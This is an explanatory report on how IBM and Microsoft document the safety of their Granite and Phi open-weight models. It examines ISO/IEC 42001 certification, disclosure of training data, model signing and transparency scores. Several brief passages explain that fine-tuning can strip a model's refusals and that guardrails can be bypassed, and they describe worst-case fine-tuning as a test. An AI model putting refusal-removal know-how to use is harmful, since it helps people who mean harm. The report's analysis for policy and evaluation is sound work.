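# How IBM Granite and Microsoft Phi document the safety of their open models

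## The two model families and what a safety document can record

IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi are families of small language models, AI systems that read and write text. Both companies let anyone download the models, run them on their own machines and change them. With each release, the companies publish documents on how they built the model, what it is for and how it behaved in tests. On safety, these documents mostly cover how the companies govern their work and how often the models produce offensive, biased or otherwise unwanted text. They contain little on whether a model could help somebody cause mass harm.

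### The models

IBM sells mainly to other businesses and builds Granite for them. In the launch article, *IBM Granite 4.0*, Soule and Bergmann recommend the largest 4.0 model for customer support and for agents, meaning programs that call other software to finish a task. They recommend the smaller ones for local hardware and quick, repetitive jobs. The accounting firm EY and the arms maker Lockheed Martin tried the models before launch.

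Microsoft's research arm developed Phi to see how far a small model could get on carefully chosen training material. For Phi-4, that material was text written by other models and selected documents such as academic books, according to Tweakers' *Microsoft maakt zijn kleine taalmodel Phi-4 opensource*. Phi suits developers who want to build a model into their own product. Microsoft itself used Phi-4-mini for a year to run the text-generation and writing functions that its Edge browser offers to websites (Microsoft, 2026).

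Size here means the number of parameters, or weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training that determine its output. A "14B" model has 14 billion of them. Stored at two bytes each, they take up about 28 gigabytes, and common compression methods can shrink them enough to fit on a good laptop. The table lists the main releases since 2024.

| Date | Release | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| April–May 2024 | Phi-3 (mini, small, medium) | 3.8B, 7B, 14B |
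| August 2024 | Phi-3.5 (mini, vision, MoE) | 3.8B, 4.2B, 42B (6.6B active) |
| December 2024 | Phi-4 (open download from January 2025) | 14B |
| February 2025 | Phi-4-mini, Phi-4-multimodal | about 4B, 5.6B |
| April 2025 | Granite 3.3 | 2B, 8B |
| April 2025 | Phi-4-reasoning, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 14B, 14B, about 4B |
| October 2025 | Granite 4.0 (Micro, Tiny, Small) | 3B, 7B (1B active), 32B (9B active) |
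| March 2026 | Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | 15B |
| April 2026 | Granite 4.1 | 3B, 8B, 30B |
| August 2026 | Granite 4.2 | 3B, 8B, 30B |
| August 2026 | Granite Speech 5.0 Turbo CTC (two versions) | 470M |

"Active" parameters are the ones a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses for a given piece of text, which are only part of its total. "Reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer.

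Small models can still be capable. Van Weelie (2026), in *IBM releases Granite 4.2*, reports that the 30B model scored 57.00 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults that a model has to repair. The figure comes from IBM's own testing. OODA Loop's *Microsoft's most capable new Phi 4 AI model* says the best of the 2025 Phi reasoning models matched OpenAI's o3-mini on at least one benchmark.

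Microsoft's newest small open model is Aion Instruct, which does not carry the Phi name. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*, reports that the company made it generally available on 19 November 2026 and replaced Phi-4-mini with it in Edge. It is unclear whether Microsoft plans more Phi models.

The releases also build on one another. Microsoft made Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B by joining an image-processing model to Phi-4-reasoning, as SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft open-sources multimodal reasoning model with 15B parameters* (2026) explains. Phi-4-reasoning is itself a further-trained Phi-4. IBM released four generations of Granite language models in sixteen months. Each round of training can change how a model responds, so somebody has to check whether one version's safety test results hold for the next.

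### What it means to release the weights

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A hosted model instead stays on the developer's servers, and customers use it over the internet.

IBM releases the Granite language models under the Apache 2.0 licence. Microsoft has usually used the MIT licence for Phi since January 2024, when it replaced Phi-2's non-commercial research licence with MIT (Willison, 2024, *Microsoft Research relicense Phi-2 as MIT*). Both licences let people use, alter and sell the models if they keep the legal notices, and Apache 2.0 also explicitly grants patent rights. Neither licence limits what the models may be used for, whereas some other developers, such as Meta with its Llama models, attach a list of forbidden uses. Granite has at least one exception. One of the two new speech models is for non-commercial use only because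 IBM trained it on restricted data, according to IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents*.

A developer cannot take back a release of this kind. If IBM found a serious fault in Granite 4.2, it could delete the files from Hugging Face, the public site where most developers share models, but copies would remain on other download services and on the computers of everyone who had already downloaded them. IBM could not withdraw permission to use those copies either, because Apache 2.0 grants it irrevocably. IBM could publish a corrected version, and careful customers would switch to it, but others could keep using the faulty one.

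After launching a hosted model, the developer can watch for abuse, close accounts, put a filter in front of the model or quickly replace it. A developer that releases the weights can't do any of this for copies that run elsewhere. Anyone with the weights can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. Fine-tuning is one of the selling points of Granite 4.2, and a bank might use it to teach the model about its own products. Somebody else can use the same method to train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

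On 24 July 2026, IBM and Microsoft signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asks American policymakers to support open models and avoid "premature restrictions" on them. Fortune (2026) named Nvidia and Microsoft as the leaders of the coalition. The signatories concede that the original developer cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that a wide community can find and fix faults, and that closed models can also be breached or misused. They ask for testing, red teaming and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

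A model might make possible a harm that has not yet been demonstrated, and tests of dangerous capability exist to catch such harms before they happen.

The copy of the letter that Nvidia posted has 25 signatories, but by 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270. The letter fits existing federal policy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) leaves the decision to release open-source and open-weight models to their developers and commits the government to creating a supportive environment for them. Microsoft also has commercial motives. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* points out that Microsoft earns its money from cloud computing and office software, so a wide choice of cheap models on Azure suits it better than depending on OpenAI or Anthropic. That is a fair point about motive, but it does not settle whether the safety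 argument is right.

### Where the documents come from

Most open models come with a model card and a technical report. The model card is the developer's short description of the model's uses, training, test results and limits, published alongside the model's files. The technical report is a longer paper on how the developer built and tested the model. Outsiders don't normally review either document before release. The European Open Source AI Index (2026), a Dutch-funded project that grades how open such models are, lists a model card, two preprints and a limited summary of the training data for the Phi-4 family. It found no peer-reviewed paper.

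The form is less than a decade old, and researchers at both companies helped to invent it. In 2018 Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft, first circulated *Datasheets for Datasets*, which proposed that every dataset come with a sheet like the one that accompanies an electronic component. The sheet would explain why the data exist, what they contain, how people collected them and what they are unsuitable for. The same year Arnold and colleagues at IBM published *FactSheets*, which applied a similar idea to whole AI services. They modelled it on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer attests that its own product meets certain requirements.

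Model cards followed in 2019, when Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, mostly at Google, published *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They mainly called on developers to break test results down by group, so that a good average could not hide poor performance for groups such as darker-skinned women. Their two worked examples were a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that scores comments for toxicity.

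Those examples probably explain some of what Granite and Phi documents look like today. A smile detector can be unfair or be used where it shouldn't be, and a card that states intended uses and breaks down error rates deals with both problems quite well. A smile detector seems unlikely to help anyone make a weapon, so there was no strong reason to include a heading for that risk. Documents for general-purpose language models later inherited the same format.

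Nearly all of these documents use the term post-training, which means the training that follows the main run and teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Most of the way a model responds to users comes from this stage. For Granite 4.2, IBM Research started with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. The reinforcement learning covered mathematics, science and code first, and then, for the 8B and 30B models, office-style tasks with several steps.

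In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The testers may be employees, contractors or members of the public. IBM, for instance, pays outsiders through the security company HackerOne for faults they find in Granite. A common technique is the jailbreak, a prompt written to bypass a model's safety training.

### Governance, output and capability

"Safety" in these documents can refer to three different subjects, and a reader who confuses them will be more reassured than the evidence justifies.

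A safety document can record how the company governed development: who was responsible, which risks staff assessed and what records they kept. For example, Soule and Bergmann announced that Granite had gained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, after an outside audit lasting months. IBM also signs the Granite 4.0 files cryptographically, so that a customer can check that a download came from IBM and that nobody has altered it. The certification and the signatures are useful to a company choosing a supplier, but neither involves measuring what the model writes.

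A safety document can also record how often the model gives harmful output. The developer sends the model a set of test prompts, has people or another model judge the answers, and reports the share that break a safety policy, often called the defect rate. Microsoft's technical report on Phi-3, for example, compares the share of harmful responses that its red team drew from Phi-3-mini before and after safety training. The rate depends heavily on which prompts the testers chose and how strict the judge was, so rates from two developers are seldom comparable.

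Testers also assess whether the model could help someone who means harm, such as a person trying to culture a pathogen or break into a network, get further than they would without it. Refusals interfere with this test because a model that declines to answer may still be capable of giving the answer, so some developers remove them first. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and measured the result. OpenAI calls this method malicious fine-tuning. "Worst-case fine-tuning" describes such tests by any developer, because they aim to estimate the worst that a released model could become.

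Good results on governance or output do not imply good results on capability. A well-audited company could release a model that refuses every question about pathogens, and so scores zero for defects in that category, but still contains knowledge that a few hours of fine-tuning would bring out. The same company could release a model that constantly insults its users but might contain no useful knowledge of biology.

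The gap between output and capability is wider for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because the developer of a hosted model keeps the refusals in place and an attacker has to work around them. The defect rate of an open model describes the files as the company released them, and it stops applying once somebody retrains them. A guardrail model, which checks another model's inputs and outputs for risk, has a similar weakness, because an attacker running the open model at home will leave the guardrail out. Businesses do have good reason to use one. IBM offers a guardrail model called Granite Guardian, and IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* recommends it for jobs such as monitoring a customer-facing chatbot.

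Testing a model's capabilities with its refusals removed does give evidence about what a retrained copy can do, but that evidence is limited by the testers' skill and budget. Someone with better data or newer methods may later draw more capability from the same files, which will still be available to download.

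## What ISO/IEC 42001 certification examines, and what IBM's covers

IBM's main outside evidence about how it governs Granite is its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023, and *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes it as the first international standard to set requirements for an AI management system (AIMS). An AIMS consists of the policies, roles, risk assessments and records an organisation uses to govern its AI work.

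### The standard, clause by clause

Organisations of any size that provide or use AI products can apply the standard. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same outline as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security.

Under Clause 4, the organisation works out whom its AI work affects and what those people expect, then sets the scope of its management system. This choice matters a lot for a company as large as IBM. ISO/IEC (2023) defines "organisation" so that it can mean only the part of a larger company within the system's scope, so one product group can hold a certificate while the rest of the company has none.

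Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Clause 6 requires two assessments. The risk assessment starts from the organisation's objectives for its AI work and covers what could go wrong, how likely it is and how serious it would be. The AI system impact assessment starts from the people the system could affect, including society at large. For example, a lender might list a biased credit model as a legal risk in the risk assessment, and use the impact assessment to work out what happens to people the model wrongly refuses. The organisation then uses the results of the impact assessment in its risk assessment.

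The organisation next decides how to treat each risk. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls, or measures the organisation can adopt, under nine objectives. ISOQAR's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Gap Analysis* (2025), a checklist from a certification firm, explains them in plain English. The table gives examples for each objective.

| Annex A group | Controls | What an organisation does, for example |
|---|---|---|
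| A.2 Policies | 3 | Adopts an AI policy and reviews it |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Assigns roles and gives staff a confidential way to raise concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Documents its data, tools, computing and expertise |
| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Considers effects on people and society, including misuse |
| A.6 Life cycle | 9 | Sets release criteria, tests against them, monitors and keeps logs |
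| A.7 Data | 5 | Records where data came from and checks their quality |
| A.8 Information for others | 4 | Tells users about limits and incidents |
| A.9 Use | 3 | Sets rules for responsible use and human oversight |
| A.10 Third parties | 3 | Divides responsibilities among suppliers and customers |

An organisation doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls. It writes a statement of applicability, which Hyperproof explains lists the controls that apply and those that don't, with reasons. For instance, a company that buys all its models might exclude some controls on model design.

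Clauses 7 and 8 cover the staff, documents and day-to-day work needed to carry out these plans. The organisation repeats its assessments at planned intervals and when something significant changes. Clause 9 requires it to monitor results, run internal audits and report to top management. Clause 10 requires it to correct any failure to meet a requirement (a "nonconformity") and to keep improving the system.

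ISO/IEC state that the standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes", and they let organisations combine other frameworks with their own experience. Two developers can therefore both conform while rating risks by different methods and acting on them at different thresholds.

### How an organisation gets a certificate

Certification is voluntary. Specialist firms, rather than ISO, audit and certify organizations, and accreditation bodies check that those firms are competent and impartial. Since 2025 a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001. IBM's auditor is Schellman. According to Schellman (2024), it was the first firm that ANAB, an American accreditation body, approved for this work, on 24 September 2024.

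The first audit has two stages under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. At stage one, auditors mainly review documents such as the scope, the AI policy, the risk method and the statement of applicability, and decide whether the organisation is ready for stage two. At stage two, they interview staff and sample records to see whether people follow the procedures. If a procedure requires a named manager to approve every model release, an auditor can pick a release and ask to see the record of its approval.

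Auditors grade nonconformities as major or minor. A major one casts doubt on whether the management system can work as intended, and the certifier must verify that the organisation has corrected it before issuing a certificate. For a minor one, the certifier only has to accept the organisation's plan to fix it.

Certificates typically last three years, with a smaller surveillance audit each year and a fuller recertification audit at the end. For example, the certificate that the Austrian certifier CIS (2026) issued to Semantic Web Company and Ontotext runs from 14 April 2026 to 13 April 2029. It lists the version and date of the companies' statement of applicability, so a customer knows which document to ask for.

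### What IBM reports about its audit

Gauthier and Leist announced in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that Schellman had audited the AI management system for IBM's Granite language models. They reported that the process took under three months and produced "zero non-conformities".

Soule and Bergmann made the process sound more substantial when they launched Granite 4.0, describing an "extensive, months-long external audit". Both descriptions would fit a ten-week process, but neither is very informative about the audit's depth, because calendar time includes waiting for documents and meetings. The number of days auditors spent on the work would be a better guide, but IBM's announcements don't give it.

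IBM's accounts of the result also differ. In *IBM's Open Source AI Security Baseline Framework*, Le Hors and Leist report "zero major non-conformities", so there may have been minor ones. Leist co-wrote both pieces, so "major" may be a deliberate qualification or just loose wording. The audit report would show whether there were minor non-conformities. IBM could have earned the certificate either way, but the claim of a perfect score deserves little weight because IBM describes the result in two ways.

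The announcement doesn't date the certificate. Soule and Bergmann placed the award earlier in the month of the Granite 4.0 launch. Crouse (2025), in *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI*, dates the launch to 2 October 2025. The award probably came in the first days of October or, if they drafted the article before the launch, in September. On the usual three-year cycle, the certificate would expire around autumn 2028, and the first surveillance audit would have been due by about autumn 2026. IBM's web page *Granite trust, safety and security*, which already includes instructions for checking Granite 5.0 files, still describes the management system as certified but doesn't report the result of a surveillance audit.

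### Which Granite models the certificate covers

A certificate normally includes a scope statement defining what the auditors examined, and some companies publish theirs. ServiceNow, which sells workplace software, limits its scope to the AI management system supporting ServiceNow AI. Its statement says the company is both a producer and a provider of AI, and cites a statement of applicability dated 22 August 2025. Oracle, another Schellman client, names the services that each of its certified systems supports. IBM has published this kind of information for a different standard, ISO/IEC 27001. That certificate, from Bureau Veritas, describes the scope of IBM's corporate security system and cites a statement of applicability from May 2026.

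IBM's announcement and trust page describe what is certified only as "Granite language models", and give neither the formal scope statement nor a certificate number. People can search for certificate numbers by company name in Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory*, and a customer could ask IBM for the certificate. Without the certificate, readers have only IBM's general description to determine whether a particular model is covered.

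The Granite 4.1 and 4.2 language models are probably within the certificate's scope. A management-system certificate applies to continuing work, so IBM doesn't need a new one for each release if the same group develops it under the same procedures. But the original auditors finished before Granite 4.0 came out, so they can't have examined the release records of 4.1 or 4.2. Only a later surveillance audit could have sampled those records.

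IBM's certificate seems unlikely to cover Granite Vision or Speech. IBM Research's Granite 4.1 announcement lists the language models separately from the vision, speech, embedding and guardian models. If the certificate uses "language models" in the same sense, it excludes the other types. Guardian is a harder case because IBM made Guardian 4.1 by fine-tuning the Granite 4.1 8B language model. The certified management system may well have governed the base model but not the fine-tuning. The announcement doesn't mention ISO/IEC 42001 for any of these models, so a buyer should assume that Guardian, Vision and Speech are outside the scope until IBM shows otherwise.

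### Microsoft's certificates and Phi

Microsoft has several ISO/IEC 42001 certifications, mostly for finished products. The first, in March 2025, covered Copilot Chat and Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in programs such as Word and Outlook. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that a second audit in 2026 again found no nonconformities, and that Microsoft had brought Copilot Studio under the same management system. Microsoft calls the 2026 result a recertification. Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* describes it as a surveillance audit, which better fits the usual three-year certification cycle.

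In July 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced certification for Security Copilot and for Azure AI Foundry Models, a service that gives Azure customers access to a range of AI models. Mastermind, a certifier accredited by the International Accreditation Service, issued the certification. By 2026 Microsoft had eight certified products, including GitHub Copilot, Microsoft Foundry and several health-care assistants, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft 365 Copilot przeszedł kluczowy audyt bezpieczeństwa z doskonałym wynikiem*.

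Phi is not on that list or in Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*, which names only Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat as services in scope.

The Foundry certificate comes closest, because Microsoft offers Phi models through Foundry. Microsoft says that this certification includes Azure OpenAI models but doesn't mention Phi. Even if it includes every model on the service, it may cover only how Microsoft hosts them, and not how researchers chose Phi's training data or decided that a model was ready. It also wouldn't apply to a copy of Phi running on someone's laptop.

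Microsoft makes it easier than IBM does to check what its certification covers. It directs customers to its Service Trust Portal for certificates and audit reports, and the Foundry scope statement there should show whether the development of Phi is included. Judging by the public evidence, no ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers that development, and the main safeguard before release is Microsoft's internal review.

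### Certified systems and "certified models"

IBM often describes the certificate as though the models had earned it. Soule and Bergmann called Granite 4.0 the world's first open models to receive ISO 42001 certification. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* places Granite among the first large language models to earn it. Crouse's news report repeated the claim.

The standard sets no minimum accuracy, no maximum rate of harmful answers and no limit on dangerous knowledge, so a model can't be certified under it. IBM could have received the same certificate even if Granite 4.0 had refused only half as many harmful requests, provided that the company measured, recorded and dealt with the problem under its own procedures.

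*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests to a documented and audited process for handling AI risks, not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. It adds that the standard for certification bodies makes the same point. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. An assessor using the catalogue examines a single AI system step by step and collects evidence about properties such as fairness, reliability and security. Such an assessment could at least support a claim about a model.

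Loose wording about certification can mislead buyers. Nemko Digital (2025), part of a testing and certification group that has a partnership with IBM, wrote that Granite's "pre-certified compliance status" would let banks deploy AI faster and cut their compliance costs. A bank may save some time because IBM has already documented its side of the work. But IBM's certificate doesn't cover the bank, which still has to assess its own fraud detector or customer chatbot. Microsoft is clearer on this point. It tells customers who want certification for their use of Copilot that they must hire an assessor to examine their own controls.

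Certification also doesn't establish compliance with the EU's AI Act. The Act gives a presumption of conformity to companies that follow certain European standards, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* predicts that these will be standards that European standards bodies are still drafting. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 system would have done much of the necessary work, but its certificate wouldn't give it that presumption.

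### Following a weapons risk through an audit

Companies normally keep their risk assessments confidential, so this example uses an imaginary developer of a small open-weight model. One risk is that somebody uses the model to help make a chemical weapon.

The developer first has to think of the risk. Annex C of the standard lists sources of AI risk such as lack of explainability and model drift (changes in performance over time). Under ISOQAR's checklist, organisations should consider potential misuse, such as election interference. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a scoring method for AI risks, points out that the standard has no technical classification of AI failures. An auditor should object if the impact assessment omits misuse entirely, but whether anybody raises chemical weapons in particular depends on what the developer's staff and the auditor know.

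Suppose the developer does list weapons misuse. Its staff score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for severity, multiply the two numbers, and treat any risk that scores 8 or more. They give weapons misuse a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 5, for a score of 5. They give offensive language a likelihood of 4 and a severity of 3, for a score of 12. Under its own rules, the developer must treat the risk of offensive language but may accept the risk of weapons misuse.

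The auditor can check that the developer wrote the method down, that competent people applied it and that the right manager accepted the remaining risk. A good auditor would also ask why the likelihood is only 1. The staff might answer that the model is small, that textbooks contain the same information and that stronger models are freely available. The standard doesn't require the developer to test these arguments by experiment, and an auditor who specialises in management systems may not know enough chemistry to dispute them.

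A more cautious developer would decide to reduce the risk by training the model to refuse. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* describes a process of this kind at IBM, in which staff turn each of about 80 policies on answering sensitive questions into training examples. An auditor could choose one policy, find out who approved it, look at the examples and check whether anyone tested the result.

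Before release, the developer tests the model against criteria it sets itself. If the developer requires 95 refusals out of 100 weapons questions and the model refuses 97, the release meets the criterion. This test doesn't measure what the model could do after someone trains the refusals away. If the model refuses only 90, the developer can train it further, but ISOQAR's checklist also mentions reassessing the intended use and adjusting the performance standards. With a documented reason, the developer might lower the required number of refusals and still conform to the standard.

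The controls on monitoring and logging fit open-weight models poorly, because the developer can't monitor copies that other people run. The developer could explain this in its statement of applicability and rely on outsiders to report problems.

Certification mostly checks whether a company keeps its own commitments, so its value for any given risk depends on what those commitments are. A developer with stricter rules would face a much tougher audit. If its policy required worst-case fine-tuning before every open release and staff skipped the test, the auditor should record a nonconformity. Readers can't tell from IBM's certificate what the company committed to. IBM could hold the certificate whether it had privately tested Granite for weapons capability, decided against such a test, or never considered one.

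### What the certificate is worth

The certificate still provides an outside check that a model card can't. The public has to take IBM's word for how it tracks training data and approves releases, whereas Schellman could ask to see the records. Annual audits also give staff a reason to keep following the procedures after the first certification, which seems especially useful because IBM updates Granite so often.

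Certification also saves buyers effort. A hospital choosing a language model is unlikely to have the time or access to inspect each supplier's procedures. *Operationalizing Regulations into Code* (2026) proposes a method for selecting language models for software engineering. It uses ISO/IEC 42001 to judge the provider's maturity, and indicators from a framework by NIST, the American standards agency, to judge the model's technical robustness. Buyers of Granite would also do well to judge the two separately.

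There is less evidence that certification improves outcomes. *CORTEX* cites studies by Mazzinghy and colleagues (2025) and Ranjbar and colleagues (2024), which report gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust in logistics and clinical settings. Better resilience may well help users, but reputation and trust can rise even if an AI system becomes no safer. Schellman markets certification partly as a way to "reassure stakeholders", but that reassurance is useful only if it matches what the auditors examined.

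Independence is also a concern, because the organisation under audit normally chooses and pays its certifier. Gauthier and Leist describe a "trusted, long-term relationship" between IBM and Schellman, and in their announcement Schellman's chief executive calls her firm IBM's partner. Financial auditors face a similar conflict of interest, and accreditation exists partly to control it. None of this suggests Schellman was lenient, but outsiders can't judge the audit's rigour from a press release.

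For AI that controls physical machines, *CEDAR-42001* (2026) addresses the gap between good management and a safe product. Its method keeps the auditor's finding on each requirement unchanged, along with the evidence behind it, and adds a separate judgement about how well the deployed system is protected. The paper tries this method on the Cruise robotaxi accident. A version for language models could put the audit findings on misuse next to the results of a capability test.

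Secrecy is the easiest problem to fix. *SECure* (2020), which predates ISO/IEC 42001 and discusses certification in general, criticizes companies for advertising certification marks widely while the statement of applicability is hard to obtain. As a result, it says, the public can't tell which parts of a system the auditors covered. It proposes making the statement part of the certificate. IBM could do much the same for Granite by publishing its scope statement and its list of included and excluded controls, without any confidential details.

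## What IBM discloses about how Granite is built

IBM keeps its audit report private but publishes a great deal about how it made the models. The fullest account is the *IBM Transparency Report* from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, in which IBM answers 100 questions from the center. IBM prepared its answers in mid-2025, so most of them describe Granite 3 rather than the current 4.2 models.

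### Following the data

IBM gets its training data from public datasets, its own web crawler, paid licences and other AI models. The largest public sources include FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline, which are filtered collections of web pages, and StarCoderdata and GitHub Clean, which contain code. The licensed material comes from OntoChem, Webhose, Scale and the engineering association IEEE. IBM says it doesn't train on anything customers type into watsonx, its commercial AI platform.

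A dataset must pass IBM's clearance process before the Granite team can train on it. IBM Research says that every document is tagged with its licence status, and that the system holding the documents connects to a company-wide data governance review. Neither account includes the criteria for clearance or the number of datasets that fail.

IBM gives much more detail about filtering. Its software checks each code repository's licence against a fixed list and drops repositories whose licences aren't permissive enough. It also drops web pages from sites on a blocklist of those known for pirated or harmful content. It then extracts the text and keeps 12 languages. English accounts for about 80% of the documents that aren't code.

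The software removes duplicates in two passes. To find exact copies, it calculates a hash of each document, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character changes, and deletes duplicates with matching hashes. To find near-copies, it estimates what fraction of the distinct pieces of text in two documents appear in both. Two news stories that contain 100 distinct phrases between them and share 80 would score 0.8. If the score is high enough, the software keeps only one of the two documents.

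Further filters screen for malware and for hateful, abusive or profane text. Quality rules then discard pages that are mostly formatting, such as those with bullet points on more than 90% of their lines.

IBM keeps the results in a store called the Data Management Framework Lakehouse, which Gauthier and Leist say manages more than 2.7 petabytes of training data. IBM Research says the company gathered 10 petabytes. The two figures may count different things or come from different dates, but IBM doesn't explain the difference. A Granite language model trains on far less than either amount. Granite 3 8B trained on 12 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which at roughly four bytes each is 48 terabytes, or less than 2% of 2.7 petabytes. The store also holds records of most of the material IBM rejected.

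Some of IBM's claims about the data need qualifying. IBM Research says its staff avoided copyrighted content. IBM screens out known piracy sites and code with unsuitable licences, but FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline come from general web crawls, and most web pages are under copyright even if they carry no notice. IBM also told Stanford that it acquired no new human-generated data, but IBM Research describes working with two companies, DataForce to collect extra safety data and Defined.ai to get more varied examples. That work may have been for later models or separate add-ons.

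IBM generated Granite's synthetic data with five models, including Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE and two from Mistral. IBM can use its records to identify which model wrote a passage, but not to trace what another developer's model was trained on.

IBM gives direct access to Granite's training data only to staff at Red Hat, its subsidiary, and to Schellman for the ISO/IEC 42001 audit. For everyone else, the Granite 3.0 technical report lists the datasets over nine pages and links to the public ones, so a researcher could collect much of the same material but not the licensed or internal parts.

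### Compute, energy and cost

IBM also reports the compute used to train Granite 3.0 8B and shows how it calculated the figure. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and several laws use it to determine which models are subject to extra requirements.

| Quantity | IBM's estimate | How IBM calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 5.66 × 10²³ FLOP | 832,102 GPU-hours × 6.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per GPU-hour |
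| Energy | 757 MWh | GPU-hours × 700 watts × 1.3 for data-centre overhead |
| Carbon | 295.2 tonnes CO₂ equivalent | Energy × the US average of 0.39 kg per kWh |
| Water | 2.1 million litres | Energy × 2.83 litres per kWh |
| Cost | $10 million | GPU-hours at $2.25 each, with a share of work common to several models |

The compute figure is believable. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six, a common rule of thumb, gives about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP for this model. The training time is harder to explain, because IBM says it used 768 chips over 120 days, but that many chips running continuously would reach 832,102 chip-hours in about 45 days. Interruptions, or stages that used fewer chips, could account for the difference.

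IBM puts the total compute for developing the Granite 3.0 family, including experiments, at 5.30 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than nine times the compute for the 8B model's final run. Of the $10 million cost, only $2 million went to the final pre-training run, while $4 million went to processing data.

### What a signature proves

IBM signs recent Granite models with open-source tools from a project called Sigstore. NVIDIA, which signs its own models in the format these tools use, describes what a signature contains. The process works like this:

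1. The signing software calculates a hash of every file in the release, including the weights and the settings.
2. It puts the hashes in a list and signs the whole list. The signature goes in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
3. The person signing logs in with an IBM account, and Sigstore ties the signature to that identity. As Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, a public log can record the event so that others can check it later.
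4. The customer downloads the model and its signature, then runs a checking program that knows which IBM account to expect.
5. The program recalculates the hashes. If a file is missing, altered or new, or if somebody else signed the list, the check fails.

A successful check is good evidence that the files came from IBM and have not changed since IBM signed them. It would detect a copy of Granite that someone had altered to include malicious code and uploaded under IBM's name. But customers have to run the check themselves, because the model works just as well without it. IBM still calls signing an experimental feature.

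The signature is not evidence that the model behaves safely. IBM could sign a model that was trained on poisoned data or that gave dangerous advice, and the files would still pass every check. The signature also does not list the training data, though OpenSSF, the security group behind the format, plans to add that kind of information later.

IBM's signature also stops being useful once somebody changes the model. A bank that fine-tunes Granite on its own products changes the weights, so the original check will fail even though the bank has done nothing wrong. The bank can sign the new version, but that signature will verify only the bank's files. Compression also makes the original check fail, and Ollama, one of the main download services for Granite, supplies a compressed version by default. A version trained to remove Granite's refusals will fail too, but the person who made it has no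 reason to run the check.

### The 2025 Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded the answers of IBM and 12 other companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover the data, computing and other resources behind a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards.

Seven companies, including IBM, wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled their disagreements by discussion. The companies could then respond and supply more information, which raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

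Granite 3.3 scored 95 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), against an average of 41. This was the highest score in the index's three editions. IBM earned all 34 points for resources, but some of those points are based on figures for an earlier model, Granite 3.0 8B, so they don't fully describe Granite 3.3.

IBM missed five indicators. It didn't disclose usage by country, its largest enterprise users or how often it enforces its usage policy. It also gave outsiders no way to reproduce a test of its safety training, and didn't measure how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Overlap can raise a model's score because the model has already seen the questions. No company earned the point for overlap, though IBM said it would report the figure for Granite 4.

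IBM's lead over other companies partly reflects the effort it put into reporting. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Nemko Digital's *The Transparency Divergence in AI* gives IBM's 2024 score as 64, but progress since then is hard to judge because the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged between the two editions.

The index scores disclosure, not safety, so a company can earn a point by admitting that it doesn't do something. IBM got one for stating that it doesn't work with any government or AI safety institute on evaluating Granite after development, and another for stating that it has no way to detect text generated by Granite. At least a dozen of its 95 points came from reporting that something didn't exist, didn't apply or wasn't available to it. Those answers are useful to a buyer, but a developer with no safety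 measures could earn many of the same points by disclosing that it has none.

IBM (2025) argues that businesses that understand how models are built and governed "can trust the outputs". Knowing where the training data came from helps a business decide what to test, but it still needs to test the model.

### What IBM disclosed about risk

IBM earned all five points for disclosing risks and four of five for disclosing mitigations, the measures meant to reduce those risks. It told Stanford that it considers seven risks when developing Granite: explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal information.

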